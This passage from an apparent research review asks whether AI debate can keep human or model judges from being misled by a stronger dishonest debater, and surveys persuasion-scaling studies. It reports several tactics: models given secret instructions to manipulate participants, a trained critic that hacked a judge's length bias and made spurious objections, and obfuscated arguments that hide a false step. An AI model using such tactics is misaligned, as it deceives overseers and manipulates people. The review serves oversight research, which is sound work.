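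A debate judge has agreed to read the whole exchange and decide, much like the paid participants in these persuasion experiments. Tadepalli (2026), in *Where is all the AI persuasion?*, argues that the strong experimental results have not carried over to the real world because AIs "can't make you listen", but that obstacle would do little to protect a judge. Simon (2026), in *AI is a worryingly-good persuader. But don’t panic, yet*, also expects real-world influence to be harder. Both may well be right about elections, where most people would close the chat window.

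### Newer models and other tests

Developers have already replaced most of the models that Hackenburg and colleagues tested. Hindustan Times' *Google Gemini 4 Argon is Alphabet’s most advanced model yet* compares Google's new model with GPT-6 Astra, Claude Opus 5.5 and Grok 4.7. The comparison with human experts included none of these models. Newer models are better at many things, but whether they are more persuasive depends on how persuasiveness changes with a model's size and training.

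In the largest recent test by a developer, Google DeepMind ran nine studies of Gemini 3 Pro with 10,101 participants in Britain, the United States and India (Akbulut, Elasmar and colleagues, 2026, *Evaluating Language Models for Harmful Manipulation*). Participants gave an opinion on a public policy or on a choice between two investment funds or two food supplements. They then either talked to the model, which had secret instructions to push them one way, or read cards arguing for one side. Afterwards they gave their opinion again and could act on it, for example by signing a petition or staking part of their bonus on the fund they preferred.

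The model was much more effective than the cards in finance, less so in public policy and least of all in health. In health, when its instructions did not ask for manipulation, it made people surer of a view they already leaned towards less often than the cards did. Participants described the model as dull and repetitive, and Akbulut and colleagues suggest that its safety training on health topics may be the reason. Results also differed detectably between at least two of the three countries on every measure in every domain, most often between India and the other two. A red team that tests British judges on policy questions therefore learns rather little about how Indian judges would respond to persuasion on medical questions.

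Akbulut and colleagues also varied the model's instructions. They told some versions to use manipulative tactics, such as appeals to fear or guilt and false urgency, and gave others only a goal and an instruction not to deceive or invent anything. In the policy conversations, 30.3% of responses from the versions told to manipulate contained at least one such tactic, compared with 8.8% from the others. Yet the two groups were equally effective on policy, and the versions told to manipulate did better on only a few measures in finance and health. Appeals to fear and guilt were associated with less change in belief.

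So telling a model to manipulate does not reliably make it a stronger attacker. This matches the finding that persuasion depends more on facts than on emotional appeals, but it doesn't show that lying is useless, because most tactics on the list are forms of pressure rather than false factual claims. The study had no human persuaders, so it can't show how Gemini 3 Pro compares with a champion debater.

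Developers' safety reports increasingly cover harmful manipulation. Google DeepMind (2026) has added an exploratory capability level for it to its safety framework, to track models that someone could misuse to change people's beliefs and behaviour in ways that lead to severe harm. xAI's *Grok 4.20 System Card* (2026) assesses harmful manipulation alongside weapons and cybersecurity risks.

Other evaluations measure what a model is willing to do, not how persuasive it is. Anthropic's system card for Claude Opus 5 reports that the model gave fewer failed and borderline responses on election integrity than its predecessor. *Revisiting Frontier LLMs' Attempts to Persuade on Extreme Topics* counts how often models try to persuade people of conspiracy theories and other harmful ideas when asked. In August 2025, GPT-4o and Gemini 2.5 Pro, which both also appear in Hackenburg and colleagues' experiments,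 tried almost every time on controversial and conspiratorial topics. Willingness still matters to a red team. Unlike a debater trained only to win, newer models may refuse more often than older ones or argue half-heartedly for claims they have learned to avoid, which could make them weaker attackers in a test even if they are more capable.

### Attitudes are not verdicts

None of these experiments measured the judge error rate. The policy stances had no correct answer, so changing someone's opinion did not mean misleading them. A participant who went from 40 to 53 after hearing three dozen facts may have reasoned well. Simon distinguishes persuasion, which gives people reasons they can inspect and reject, from manipulation, which works by deceiving them. The attitude scale records both in the same way. Making a false answer win could be much harder than arguing one side of a policy question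 on which reasonable people disagree.

Points on the scale also can't be converted into wrong verdicts. A 13-point shift takes someone from 45 to 58, across the midpoint, but leaves someone who started at 20 still firmly opposed. The study's closest measure to a verdict is the share of people who changed sides. Among participants who opposed a stance at the start, 48% supported it after talking to AI, compared with 24% to 34% after talking to the different groups of human persuaders. That difference is large, and it is among the people a dishonest debater most needs to win over, those who begin on the other side. But these participants were giving an opinion, whereas a judge is trying to find the right answer and knows that one of the debaters is defending a wrong one.

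The 8.6-point shift in Liu and colleagues' detective debates and the elite debaters' 8.3 pp are in different units, so their similarity is a coincidence. Liu and colleagues counted how many judges chose each side, while Hackenburg and colleagues averaged people's positions on a scale.

The persuaders also faced no opponent. Participants could object, but nobody with the persuader's knowledge was there to point out false claims or supply what the persuader had left out. This makes the experiments closer to consultancy than to debate, except that the participants were not trying to find a correct answer.

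*This House Debates AI* matched Llama 3.1 405B, which Meta released in 2024, against 20 experienced human debaters in 100 formal six-turn debates, and five people rated each debate. The model won 51.2% of the time and ranked sixth among the 21 debaters. Hackenburg and colleagues found a much clearer AI advantage, but this model was older, and the raters judged who had argued better rather than reporting how their own opinions changed. The comparison therefore can't show how much of AI's advantage disappears when an opponent responds.

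## Whether an equally strong honest opponent cancels a stronger attacker

In a debate, the attacker faces an opponent who knows as much and argues about as well. Supporters of debate can therefore respond to the attacker-strength gap by arguing that the same training that produces a better liar should also produce a better critic of lies. If so, judges might do no worse with stronger debaters than with weaker ones, and perhaps better.

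### The argument and its premises

The reply depends on three premises:

1. Both debaters come out of the same training, so the honest one gets stronger whenever the dishonest one does.
2. Refuting a falsehood is easier than sustaining it.
3. The judge can follow the refutation and see that it succeeded.

Self-play comes close to guaranteeing equal training. One model argues for the correct answer in some debates and for the incorrect answer in others, and it can use whatever it learns about arguing in both roles. Write $e(a,h)$ for the judge error rate when attacker $a$ meets honest debater $h$. Let $a_0$ and $h_0$ be today's debaters, and $a_1$ and $h_1$ a later, stronger pair. A red team that finds a stronger attacker but keeps the old honest debater measures $e(a_1,h_0)$, which may be alarmingly high. But those two would not normally meet in self-play. The reply claims only that

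$$e(a_1,h_1)\le e(a_0,h_0).$$

Equal training alone would at best keep the two sides level. The honest side gains from it only if lying is harder, and there is some reason to think it is. A false answer conflicts with the facts somewhere, and the liar has to cover every place where the conflict might show, while the honest debater needs to find only one. The judge then has to notice that the objection succeeded. In Irving and colleagues' vacation debate, anyone can tell that a two-week passport service answers the worry about getting a passport in time, but a judge reading a debate about a drug trial may not be able to tell an answer from an evasion.

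Khan, Hughes and colleagues (2024), in *Debating with More Persuasive LLMs Leads to More Truthful Answers*, put the balance between the two sides into numbers. They used Elo ratings, which are skill scores borrowed from chess. Researchers fit them to wins and losses so that the difference between two ratings predicts a win probability. Each model got a rating $E^C$ for debates in which it argued for the correct answer, and a rating $E^I$ for debates in which it argued for the incorrect one. If two copies of the model debate each other, the judge's predicted accuracy is

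$$\frac{1}{1+10^{-(E^C-E^I)/400}}.$$

The judge's accuracy depends only on the difference between the two ratings. If the honest rating is 200 points higher, the judge is right 76% of the time. If further training adds 300 points to both ratings, accuracy stays at 76%, although the attacker is now far stronger. If it adds 300 points to the dishonest rating and only 200 to the honest one, the lead shrinks to 100 points and accuracy drops to 64%. The matched-opponent argument therefore holds only if the honest rating grows at least as fast as the dishonest one, which experiments can check only for debaters that already exist.

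### Stronger debaters in 2023 and 2024

The first comparison, in *Debate Helps Supervise Unreliable Experts*, was between human speakers and GPT-4. Judges were right in 84% of debates and 74% of consultancies with human speakers, and in 78% of debates and 80% of consultancies with GPT-4. The matched-opponent argument predicts this pattern, in which skilled speakers mislead a judge who hears only them but inform a judge who also hears their opponent.

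However, neither difference between the human and GPT-4 speakers was statistically significant, and the two groups differed in more than general skill. GPT-4 was such a poor liar that in consultancy judges did better when it defended the wrong answer (87% right) than when it defended the right one (74%). Human consultants defending the wrong answer fooled judges 40% of the time. In debates, 35% of the material GPT-4 quoted repeated earlier quotes, compared with 3% for people. So the comparison covers only two levels of strength, and the weaker attacker could hardly lie convincingly.

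Khan and colleagues tested 20 debaters, enough to plot a curve, on the same kind of task, questions about science-fiction stories that the judge could not read. They made the debaters from four models by varying how the system chose or revised its arguments, for instance by writing sixteen versions and submitting the one that another model rated most convincing. The debaters met in a tournament judged by GPT-4-Turbo, and then each debated a copy of itself on new questions.

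Models were more persuasive when they had the correct answer, and this advantage grew with the debater's overall rating, so judges were more accurate when the debaters were stronger. With the most persuasive debaters, model judges reached 76% accuracy, compared with 48% without help. In consultancy, selecting for persuasiveness had the opposite effect. It helped advisers who defended wrong answers more than those who defended right ones, and judge accuracy fell. This contrast is probably the most direct support for the matched-opponent argument, because the models and questions stayed the same and the main change was the presence of a second speaker.

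In *Training Language Models to Win Debates With Self-Play Improves Judge Accuracy*, Arnesen, Rein and Michael consider the link between debater skill and judge accuracy ambiguous among the strongest debaters, those at the level of GPT-4. They also point out that the GPT-4-Turbo judge agreed with the most persuasive consultants over 90% of the time, which makes consultancy easy to beat.

Human judges in the study saw debates only between the strongest debaters. They were right 88% of the time, compared with 78% in consultancy and 60% without help. With only one level of debater strength, these results don't show whether human accuracy rises or falls as debaters improve.

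Some features of the set-up also favoured the honest side. A tool marked each quotation as verified if it matched the story, and Khan and colleagues told judges to trust only verified quotations. Model judges did worse when they saw the arguments without the quotes, because liars could make things up more easily, and did better with the quotes alone than with both. Models defending the wrong answer also often conceded, so Khan and colleagues chose plausible wrong answers and reworked their prompts to reduce this. Developers had trained all of these models to be honest, so part of the honest side's growing lead may come from reluctance to lie or inexperience at it, which a debater trained only to win might lose.

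*On scalable oversight with weak LLMs judging strong LLMs* (Kenton, Siegel and colleagues, 2024) tested a broader range of tasks. In some, the debaters could read an article that the judge couldn't. In others, called closed tasks, both sides saw the same question about mathematics, logic or science, and the debaters' only advantage over the judge was ability. All five debaters in the rating experiment did better when arguing for the correct answer, on both kinds of task. When the judge couldn't see the article, the honest side's lead seemed to grow slightly with the debater's strength, and judge accuracy rose too. On closed tasks, the lead showed no clear growth, and accuracy varied little between debaters.

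Closed tasks matter more for the anticipated attacker, which will probably reason better as well as know more. A steady lead for the honest debater would be enough to keep accuracy from falling, so the result doesn't contradict the matched-opponent argument. But it does undermine the more hopeful version, in which judges get better as debaters do. The ratings also came from opening arguments only, so they measure how much easier it is to argue for a truth than for a falsehood, without any refutation.

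Kenton and colleagues also let a model choose which answer to argue for. It chose correctly on 88% of the tasks with an article and 84% of the closed tasks. When it chose wrongly, judges caught the mistake much more often if an opponent argued for the other answer than if the model advised them alone. However, the opponent also made judges somewhat less likely to accept the model's answer when it was right.

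All of these debaters were off-the-shelf models or people, but Arnesen and colleagues trained theirs. They started with an 8-billion-parameter version of Meta's Llama 3, a small model by current standards, and trained it on existing debate transcripts. The model then debated itself. At each turn, they sampled two possible speeches and trained the model towards the one that led to a better verdict. The judge was a copy of GPT-4-Turbo fine-tuned on human judgements. Over the final round of training, the model's win rate against its own earlier and later versions rose from 31% to 67%, and judge accuracy rose by 4 percentage points. A consultant trained in a similar way became more convincing, but judges became no more accurate.

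The trained debater used 96% more quoted words than the starting version, while the trained consultant used 70% fewer and mostly repeated itself. The debater's skills worked almost as well on a second judge, an unmodified GPT-4o, as on the judge it had trained with. The consultant's skills worked much less reliably on the second judge. Training with an opponent therefore seems to have pushed the model away from tricks that fooled only one judge. This evidence is encouraging, but it comes from a weak debater with only two rounds of training.

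### How much refutation contributes

These results could mean that refuting a lie is easier than sustaining it, or the judges may have relied on something other than rebuttal. Arnesen and colleagues tested this by showing the judge two speakers who argued for opposite answers without seeing each other's speeches. Accuracy was 75%, against 77% in real debates and 68% when the judge heard a single consultant. One-turn debates, in which neither speaker could respond to the other, were also as accurate as two-turn debates. Most of debate's benefit in this experiment therefore came from hearing the evidence for both answers.

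Kenton and colleagues also found no significant difference between one round of debate and three. Khan and colleagues found that extra rounds did not help their strongest model judge and made a weaker one, GPT-3.5-Turbo, noticeably worse. In *Debate Helps Supervise Unreliable Experts*, judges rated debaters from 1 to 5 on how well they engaged with their opponents' arguments. People averaged 2.5 and GPT-4 averaged 1.6. Those debaters may not have been good enough at refutation for it to matter.

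In a newer experiment with stronger models, a single criticism did help. Elasky, Nakasako and Goyal (2026), in *Debate Helps Weak Judges Reward Stronger Models*, had one model propose a solution and a second copy of that model decide whether to agree. Both then gave speeches, and a weaker model judged whether the solution was correct. The tasks were 976 programming problems and 120 visual logic puzzles from the ARC-AGI-2 benchmark, all with answers that a computer can check. In the consultancy version, only the proposer spoke.

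The measure of judge performance was macro-F1, which gives equal weight to recognising right solutions and recognising wrong ones. Debate raised it by 14 to 16 percentage points in three of five pairings of debater and judge. One of those three was retried with a simpler prompt, and the gain was then only about 7 points. The remaining two of the five showed no detectable difference. In the three pairings that improved, judges accepted wrong solutions 7 to 10 percentage points less often without rejecting many more right ones.

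Almost all of the gain came from the critic's opening statement. Removing every later speech left 94 to 99% of verdicts unchanged in those pairings. Judges can therefore benefit a good deal when a critic points out a flaw in a specific solution, but the long exchange of attack and defence that the theory describes hardly affected the outcome. A stronger liar would probably use that exchange to explain the flaw away. The experiment included no such liar, because the critic was free to agree and the proposer was defending its own honest attempt.

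### Whether judges follow the refutation

Elasky and colleagues compared how well each critic could tell right solutions from wrong ones with how well the judge could do it alone. The critic was better in the three pairings that produced a gain. In the two that didn't, the critic and judge were about equal, so the critic had nothing to add. Under the matched-opponent argument, critics should surpass judges as models improve, and the three successful pairings were also the more capable ones.

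The judges also behaved differently in successful and unsuccessful pairings. Elasky and colleagues read the judges' correct verdicts to see whether the judge had checked the solution for itself. In the successful pairings it almost always had, at rates of 91 to 100% when a critic took part. In one of the unsuccessful pairings, the judge checked 67 to 82% of the time in consultancy but only 16 to 31% once a critic had spoken, when it tended to summarise the disagreement instead. A stronger critic would only have given that judge more confident claims to summarise. With five pairings, and both problems always appearing together, the experiment can't separate the effect of a weak critic from that of a careless judge, and Elasky and colleagues present their explanation as a hypothesis.

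The two studies from October 2026 used human judges. In Carro and colleagues' debates between copies of Claude Opus 4.5, each debater had three turns of at most 100 words. By design, about half of the judges started with a mistaken general belief about the topic. Accuracy rose from 41.3% (38 of 92 judges) to 57.6% (53 of 92). The improvement is statistically significant, but with so few judges the final figure is still compatible with the 50% expected from guessing.

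Combining several judges' verdicts helped more. When Carro and colleagues counted the votes of a group, accuracy rose from 43.1% before the debate to 62.5% after it. Weighting the votes by confidence gave 65.3%. Discussion among the judges did not improve accuracy further. Confidence was informative, since judges who reported at least 75 out of 100 were right 74% of the time.

The 57.6% figure is far below the 88% that human judges reached with Khan and colleagues' debaters. By the Elo formula, 88% gives the honest side a lead of about 350 points and 57.6% a lead of about 50, but the studies differ in so many ways that only the rough contrast is meaningful. Opus 4.5 is a much stronger model than GPT-4-Turbo, so stronger debaters clearly don't widen the honest side's lead on every task. The most obvious difference is that Khan and colleagues' judges could rely on verified quotations, while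 Carro and colleagues' judges had to decide whom to believe. Many of Carro and colleagues' judges also began with a false belief that the honest debater had to overcome.

Model judges were even less reliable in the same study. GPT-5.2 improved from 84.9% to 90.4% after reading the debates, but Claude Sonnet 4 fell from 85.3% to 78.9%, a drop just short of statistical significance. Three small open models got worse, and Google's Gemma 3 with 4 billion parameters fell from 72.3% to 47.5%. These results fit reasonably well with Irving and Askell's guess that debate works only for judges above some threshold of ability, although Claude Sonnet 4 is a capable model and also got worse.

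In the detective debates of Liu and colleagues, judges explained their verdicts in their own words. Two of the eight judges who relied on inconsistencies in the debates chose the manipulated side, compared with 119 of the other 188. Eight judges are far too few to show whether relying on inconsistencies helps. It matters more that only eight of the 196 mentioned them, because the honest debater needs judges to notice when a speaker contradicts the evidence. Some judges may have noticed without writing it down. One judge wrote about identifying with a suspect's reserved demeanour.

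### When both sides train together

Two debaters that share a model don't necessarily stay evenly matched. In *Debate Training Reduces Reward Hacking in RLAIF* (August 2026), researchers at Google DeepMind trained one model in two roles. As generator, it solved a mathematics problem, and as critic, it argued against the solution. The judge was Gemini 2.5 Flash Lite, a smaller model that they did not train. It cast eight independent votes on each debate. The generator's reward was the share of votes it won, and the critic received the rest.

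In early runs without length limits, the critic's speeches grew longer because the judge favored long answers, and the critic soon won on almost every problem. The starting model solved nearly two thirds of the problems correctly, so most of these wins were presumably against correct solutions. Both roles shared every parameter and had the same amount of training, but the dishonest side still won more because the critic had room to exploit the judge and the generator couldn't reply. The researchers think debaters will probably learn to hack the judge unless developers restrict them.

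They restored the balance by limiting critiques to 150 words. After that, the judge's ability to tell right solutions from wrong ones held up much longer than in training without a critic, where it declined steadily. The generator's accuracy peaked at 74.7%, compared with 72.6% without a critic and 77.3% when they trained it directly on the correct answers. More importantly, it stayed near its peak. When they weakened the judge further, letting the generator respond to the critique made up for the judge's weakness. This is better evidence for the value of rebuttal than any of the experiments with untrained debaters.

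So a matched opponent can protect a judge during real training, though here it did so only after the researchers adjusted the rules. They noticed the failure because they had the correct answers and could see that the critic was winning too often. If both sides had found tricks at the same rate, the win rates might have looked normal. The paper also describes concurrent work by Wells and colleagues (2026), in which debate training made solutions more accurate, but the critic learned to mislead the judge with spurious objections and hacking became worse over time.

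### Arguments whose flaw nobody can find

Barnes and Christiano reported a different problem in 2020, after their debates over physics questions at OpenAI. A dishonest human debater could win with an obfuscated argument, a long chain of reasoning to a false conclusion in which some step must be wrong but neither debater can say which. The honest debater cannot refute such an argument, despite being as strong as the dishonest one, and may lose even if the judge is attentive and fair.

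Suppose the liar's argument has 200 steps and exactly one is false. The honest debater knows the conclusion is false, perhaps from solving the problem another way, and says so. The judge reasonably asks which step fails. If the honest debater has to guess, the chance of picking the right one is 1 in 200. Otherwise the judge checks a step that is sound, which makes the liar look more trustworthy. Telling judges to distrust long arguments doesn't solve this, because some true answers need long arguments too. An opponent who attacks a sound 200-step proof will also fail to find a false step, so the two debates look alike to the judge.

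A dishonest debater only needs to know that the flaw in its argument is hard to find, not where it is. Equal training therefore doesn't guarantee equal chances, since building a confusing argument may take far less skill than finding its error. As debaters improve, they may also learn to build longer and subtler arguments. The honest side gains if skill at finding flaws improves faster than skill at hiding them, but there is no general reason to expect this.

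The later experiments mostly leave this problem out. Their debaters wrote speeches of about 100 to 150 words, often about short stories, where a good quotation can settle a question. Arnesen and colleagues acknowledge that stronger models might still find obfuscated arguments. Elasky and colleagues say that the formal analysis of the problem does not directly apply to their protocol. Prover-estimator debate is meant to reduce the liar's advantage, but UK AISI says it is still untested.

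In *Debate Helps Supervise Unreliable Experts*, Michael and colleagues accept that some debates may end in a stalemate that the judge can't make sense of. They hope that judges would then at least report being unsure, so that training could give those verdicts little weight. But their own judges were overconfident in the human debates, where verdicts given with at least 95% confidence were right 88% of the time.

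### Strategies the debaters did not find

Michael and colleagues also concede that their debaters may have failed to work out, or given up too early on, dishonest strategies strong enough to break debate. If so, the 84% accuracy is partly the result of mistakes by dishonest debaters. They point out that reading the transcripts won't settle this, because someone would have to invent a better lie and then guess whether the judge would have believed it and whether the honest debater would have caught it.

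This affects how to read their finding, and Khan and colleagues' similar one, that weak play by the honest debater was a leading cause of wrong verdicts. Both teams looked for causes only in the debates that the judge got wrong. The liar won those debates, so the visible mistakes are naturally those of the honest debater and the judge. The liar's missed opportunities would be in the debates that the judge got right, which neither team analysed in this way. A stronger honest debater would have won some of the debates that the liar won, but a stronger liar might also have won some that the judge got right, and nobody knows how many.

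### Which strengths researchers have sampled

| Study | Debaters | How strength varied | Judges | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Michael and colleagues | GPT-4, mostly student debaters | Model or person | People | 78% with GPT-4, 84% with people |
| Khan and colleagues | 20 versions of four models | Model and amount of selection | Models, and people for the strongest debaters only | Accuracy rose with strength for model judges, to 76%; people reached 88% |
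| Kenton and colleagues | Five versions of four models | Mainly the model | Models | Accuracy rose when the judge lacked the article, little change on closed tasks |
| Arnesen and colleagues | Llama 3 8B | Amount of training | Model | Accuracy rose 4 points |
| Elasky and colleagues | Five models, from Qwen3.5-35B to Opus 4.6 | Different pairings of debater and judge | Models | Debate beat consultancy in three pairings of five |
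| *Debate Training Reduces Reward Hacking in RLAIF* | A model of the Gemini 2.5 Flash class | Amount of training | Model | Judge held up under length limits |
| Carro and colleagues | Claude Opus 4.5 | Did not vary | People and models | People improved to 57.6%, models mixed |

The studies that show accuracy rising with debater strength all rely on model judges. The only study in which people judged debaters of different strengths compared GPT-4 with students, and the difference it found could be chance. So there is no curve yet relating debater strength to accuracy for human judges, whom a red team would test.

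None of these studies optimised the dishonest side alone against human judges. Khan and colleagues selected persuasive arguments for both sides, and the two training experiments improved both roles at once. Liu and colleagues came closest by strengthening only one side. However, they optimised the attack only lightly, and the strengthened side sometimes had the true answer.

Self-play may miss a winning lie that is hard to discover, so such an experiment is useful despite the matched-opponent argument that training would never produce a strong liar facing a weak honest debater. A lie can also win for a long time before the honest debater learns to answer it, and during that time the judge's verdicts reward it. Researchers could look for such lies by training the dishonest debater alone until it wins, and then training the honest one to see whether it can recover. Recovery would support the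 matched-opponent argument much better than a rise in average accuracy would. If the honest debater never recovers, the researchers have found a dishonest strategy that their training can't answer.

Khan and colleagues call their rising accuracy curve "weak evidence" that debate produces the truth under optimal play, which seems right. Among the debaters they tried, on questions about stories with checkable quotations, making both sides more persuasive didn't help the dishonest debater against the judges they used. That is a reason to expect the same from slightly stronger debaters on similar questions. The result could also have gone the other way, as it did in consultancy.

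The curve is much weaker evidence about debaters far above that range. Suppose that only debaters 300 points stronger than the best one tested can construct an obfuscated argument that holds up. The honest side's lead would then grow throughout the experiment and shrink beyond the tested range, and the data would show no sign of the reversal. Such reversals do happen under optimisation, as they did when Google DeepMind trained its mathematics model without an opponent. Elasky and colleagues also mention that Engels and colleagues (2025) fitted such curves to four oversight games, including debate, and found that success rates declined in all of them as the supervised system grew stronger.

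## What the scaling trends of persuasion can support

Researchers who study persuasion without an opponent have fitted scaling curves to the opinions of tens of thousands of people, but debate research still lacks such curves. If the curves levelled off, a test with today's models might come close to the strongest persuasion a judge will ever face, whereas if they climbed steeply, the test would soon be out of date.

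### How a persuasion trend is built

Each point on such a curve is one model. Its height is the model's effect on opinions, measured against a control group. Its horizontal position is a measure of how advanced the model is, such as its size, release date or score on a test of general ability. Size can mean the number of parameters (the adjustable values inside the model) or the amount of computation used in pre-training, the first stage, in which the model learns to predict text.

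The choice of horizontal axis changes what the curve can predict. The August 2024 and March 2025 versions of GPT-4o are roughly equal in size but differ in post-training, the later stage of training that teaches a model how to behave in conversation. The August version moved opinions by 8.6 percentage points and the March version by 11.8. If the curve plots persuasion against model size, this difference looks like scatter around the line, but if it plots persuasion against release date, the difference looks like a rise of about three points in under eight months.

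A curve of persuasiveness against model size helps predict how persuasive a larger model of the same kind would be. A curve against release date combines all the changes developers make, so it predicts next year's models only if developers keep making the same mix of changes. A capability score helps predict persuasiveness only if the test measures something that also makes a model persuasive.

Size also has a practical drawback because developers of commercial models often keep it secret, so researchers have to use outside estimates. The estimate for GPT-4.5 rests on remarks by industry insiders. The curve is therefore least certain at its right-hand end, where any extrapolation starts.

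The outcome a scaling curve measures also matters. In *Artificial intelligence can persuade people to take political actions*, Hackenburg, Hewitt and colleagues (2026) collected 17,950 responses from 14,779 people in two preregistered experiments. Conversations with AI raised the share who signed a real petition by 19.7 percentage points. But the researchers found no evidence that the effects on attitudes and on behaviour were correlated, so a curve for opinions may be a poor guide to what people do. None of these curves measures debate verdicts, which are a third kind of outcome.

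### Model size and single messages

The first large attempt to measure how persuasion scales with model size used short written messages. *Evidence of a log scaling law for political persuasion with large language models* (Hackenburg, Tappin and colleagues, 2024) tested 720 messages of about 200 words, written by 24 models on ten American policy issues. The smallest model had 70 million parameters, and the largest were GPT-4-Turbo and Claude 3 Opus. In April and May 2024, 25,982 American adults either read one message before answering questions or answered them without reading a message. The researchers published the study in 2025 as *Scaling language model size yields diminishing returns for single-message political persuasion*.

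A message from a model of average size moved opinions by 5.8 pp. The effect grew with the natural logarithm of the parameter count $N$:

$$\text{effect}=\alpha+1.26\,\ln N.$$

Doubling a model's size adds about 0.9 percentage points to its persuasive effect, and a tenfold increase adds about 2.9. Going from 7 to 14 billion parameters therefore adds as much as going from 300 to 600 billion, which costs far more. Claude 3 Opus was not significantly more persuasive than a model with 7 billion parameters, and no model was significantly more persuasive than a set of messages written by people.

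A logarithmic curve flattens but never stops rising, so it does not by itself imply a ceiling. Hackenburg and colleagues inferred an "imminent ceiling" from their explanation of why larger models did better. They scored each message for "task completion", meaning whether it was legible, stayed on topic and argued for the assigned side. This score was the only feature that reliably predicted persuasion, while length, readability, and moral or emotional language did not. After they adjusted for task completion, model size no longer had a significant effect. The largest models already had perfect scores, so they could not improve on this measure.

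The inference is plausible for short messages, but the researchers say it should be "held lightly" because they did not randomly assign model size or task completion. They also did not train the models to persuade, and they expected that doing so could raise their estimated ceiling of about 12 percentage points. They thought larger models might have abilities that don't show in a 200-word message.

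### Conversations, post-training and prompts

Conversation gives models more room to persuade than a single message does. *The Levers of Political Persuasion with Conversational AI* (Hackenburg, Tappin and colleagues, 2025, later published in *Science*) is the British study that supplied the fact-heavy strategy for the 2026 contest with human experts. Most of its participants talked to a model, while some read a 200-word message instead. Conversation was 41% more persuasive than a message for GPT-4o and 52% more persuasive for GPT-4.5.

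Across 17 models whose estimated pre-training computation spanned more than four orders of magnitude, a tenfold increase in computation was associated with 1.6 percentage points (pp) more persuasion (95% interval 1.1 to 2.1). To separate the effect of size from that of post-training, a group of open models received identical training on 100,000 ordinary conversations. The gain within that group was 1.8 pp. Among models with their developers' own post-training, it was only 0.3 pp (interval −1.2 to 1.9), so size did not reliably predict persuasion there.

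A flexible curve that was free to bend did not predict left-out data significantly better than a straight line on the logarithmic scale. The conversation data therefore show no plateau within the range tested, whereas the task-completion argument suggests one for messages. The conversation data are better evidence for a debate judge, who reads several turns of argument rather than one paragraph.

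The UK AI Security Institute's *Frontier AI Trends Report* presents these results to a general audience. It describes persuasiveness as increasing with model size for both open and commercial models, which is a stronger claim than the analysis supports, given the interval for the commercial models. The institute also warns that its trends are not a forecast, and that it may be underestimating what models can do because it often lacks access to tools for training them further.

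Hackenburg and colleagues then compared size with other ways of making a model more persuasive.

| Change | Compared with | Gain |
|---|---|---|
| Ten times the pre-training computation | Trend over 17 models | 1.6 pp |
| Newer post-training by the developer | GPT-4o of August 2024 | 3.5 pp |
| A second model picks the most persuasive reply (open models) | Same models without it | 2.3 pp |
| A second model picks the most persuasive reply (commercial models) | Same models without it | 0.6 pp |
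| Training on 9,270 persuasive conversations (open models) | Same models without it | 0.3 pp, possibly chance |
| Instruction to give facts and evidence | Instruction to "be as persuasive as you can" | 2.3 pp |
| Information about the listener | No information | 0.4 pp |

The two versions of GPT-4o differed in persuasiveness by 3.5 pp, more than the 3.2 pp the fitted line predicts for a hundredfold increase in computation. Nobody outside OpenAI knows which change in post-training caused the difference, or whether the company was trying to make the model more persuasive.

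The method that adds a second model, called a reward model, is the most relevant one for debate. The researchers trained the reward model on 56,283 conversations to predict how much a listener's opinion would change. At each turn, the persuader drafted at least twelve replies and the system sent the one with the highest predicted change. This raised the persuasive effect of an 8-billion-parameter Llama model from about 6 pp to about 9 pp, matching the August 2024 version of GPT-4o, which used roughly fifty times the computation. In the University of Oxford's *Study reveals how conversational AI can exert influence over political beliefs* (2025), Hackenburg concluded that developers can make very small, widely available models as persuasive as massive proprietary ones.

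Training a debater on judges' verdicts would also optimise against recorded human reactions, and it would go further, because the debater itself would change over many rounds. Such a debater has no obvious place on a curve of persuasiveness against model size, since it could be ordinary by every general measure and still be far more persuasive than other models of its size.

A later experiment makes it less clear which kind of training works. Dalmiere, Marchand and colleagues (2026), in *Successive Training Stages and Large Language Model Persuasion*, gave 835 Americans texts on ten political issues. Some texts came from an 8-billion-parameter Llama model after each of three training stages. The first stage used conspiracy websites, which stopped the model from refusing requests to persuade. The second used persuasive arguments, and the third used pairs of arguments in which one had changed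 more minds than the other. Training on persuasive arguments raised attitude change by 0.30 standard deviations over the conspiracy stage, and training on pairs added no detectable further change (0.03).

This nearly reverses the British result, where imitating persuasive conversations hardly helped but selecting by predicted effect did. The experiments differ in so many ways that neither refutes the other. Part of the gain in the newer experiment may have come from repairing a model that had just learned to write like a conspiracy website. That experiment may also have been poor at detecting persuasion, since its GPT-4 texts did no better than neutral text, although earlier studies found GPT-4 persuasive.

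### Whether there is a ceiling

The first argument for a ceiling on persuasiveness is that it rises slowly with model size. If each gain of 1.6 percentage points takes ten times as much computation, developers will run out of money or electricity before size alone makes models vastly more persuasive. Hackenburg and colleagues add that, according to some influential theories of communication, there is a limit to how far people can be persuaded.

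People who already agree also have less room to move. Someone who rates their agreement at 90 out of 100 can rise by at most 10 points. In the contest with human experts, Hackenburg and colleagues found that AI's advantage was 8.7 pp for people whose initial agreement was at the 25th percentile and 3.7 pp for those at the 75th. They suggest that this limit may partly explain the difference. They also note that limited attention and existing attitudes have long held back lasting changes of opinion, and that AI doesn't obviously remove either obstacle.

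Neither obstacle protects a judge much, because developers can pay the judge to read everything and the judge often has no strong opinion on the question. A bounded scale doesn't help either, because a judge only has to cross the midpoint to give a wrong verdict.

The gain from post-training is the strongest evidence against a ceiling. The measured gain from the reward model is probably a lower bound, since the model could select only among replies to one prompt, not between strategies. Hackenburg and colleagues also estimated the effect of combining the known methods, using a statistical model to pick the 500 conversations predicted to be most persuasive given the model, prompt, training and personal information involved. These moved opinions by 15.9 pp on average, and by 26.5 pp among people who disagreed at the start. The average across all conversations was 9.4 pp, well below any ceiling.

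The evidence for personalisation is weaker than its reputation suggests. The British experiments tried three ways of using people's attitudes and demographic details, and none increased persuasion by more than 1 percentage point. Dalmiere and colleagues cite an experiment by Salvi and colleagues with 900 participants, in which a GPT-4 persuader with personal information had 81.2% higher odds of persuading people than a human without it. But that comparison changes both the persuader and the information, so it doesn't isolate the effect of personalisation.

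These experiments don't cover what a system might learn about someone over months. Participants were strangers to the model, and each conversation was short. Hackenburg and colleagues leave open whether repeated conversations would sustain the effects or compound them, and they note that messages between people who already know each other can be unusually effective. One-off experiments also can't show whether a person who judges hundreds of debates between copies of one model might come to trust its way of arguing or learn to spot its tricks.

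The data also don't cover untried strategies. The British study tested eight prompts, most of them based on research into how people persuade each other. Two of the strategies, reframing an issue in terms of the listener's morals and listening at length before arguing, did worse than simply telling the model to be persuasive. A model trained on results could use strategies that aren't on a list people wrote. The evidence therefore supports slow growth in persuasiveness from model size and faster, less predictable growth from post-training, but it doesn't support any particular upper limit.

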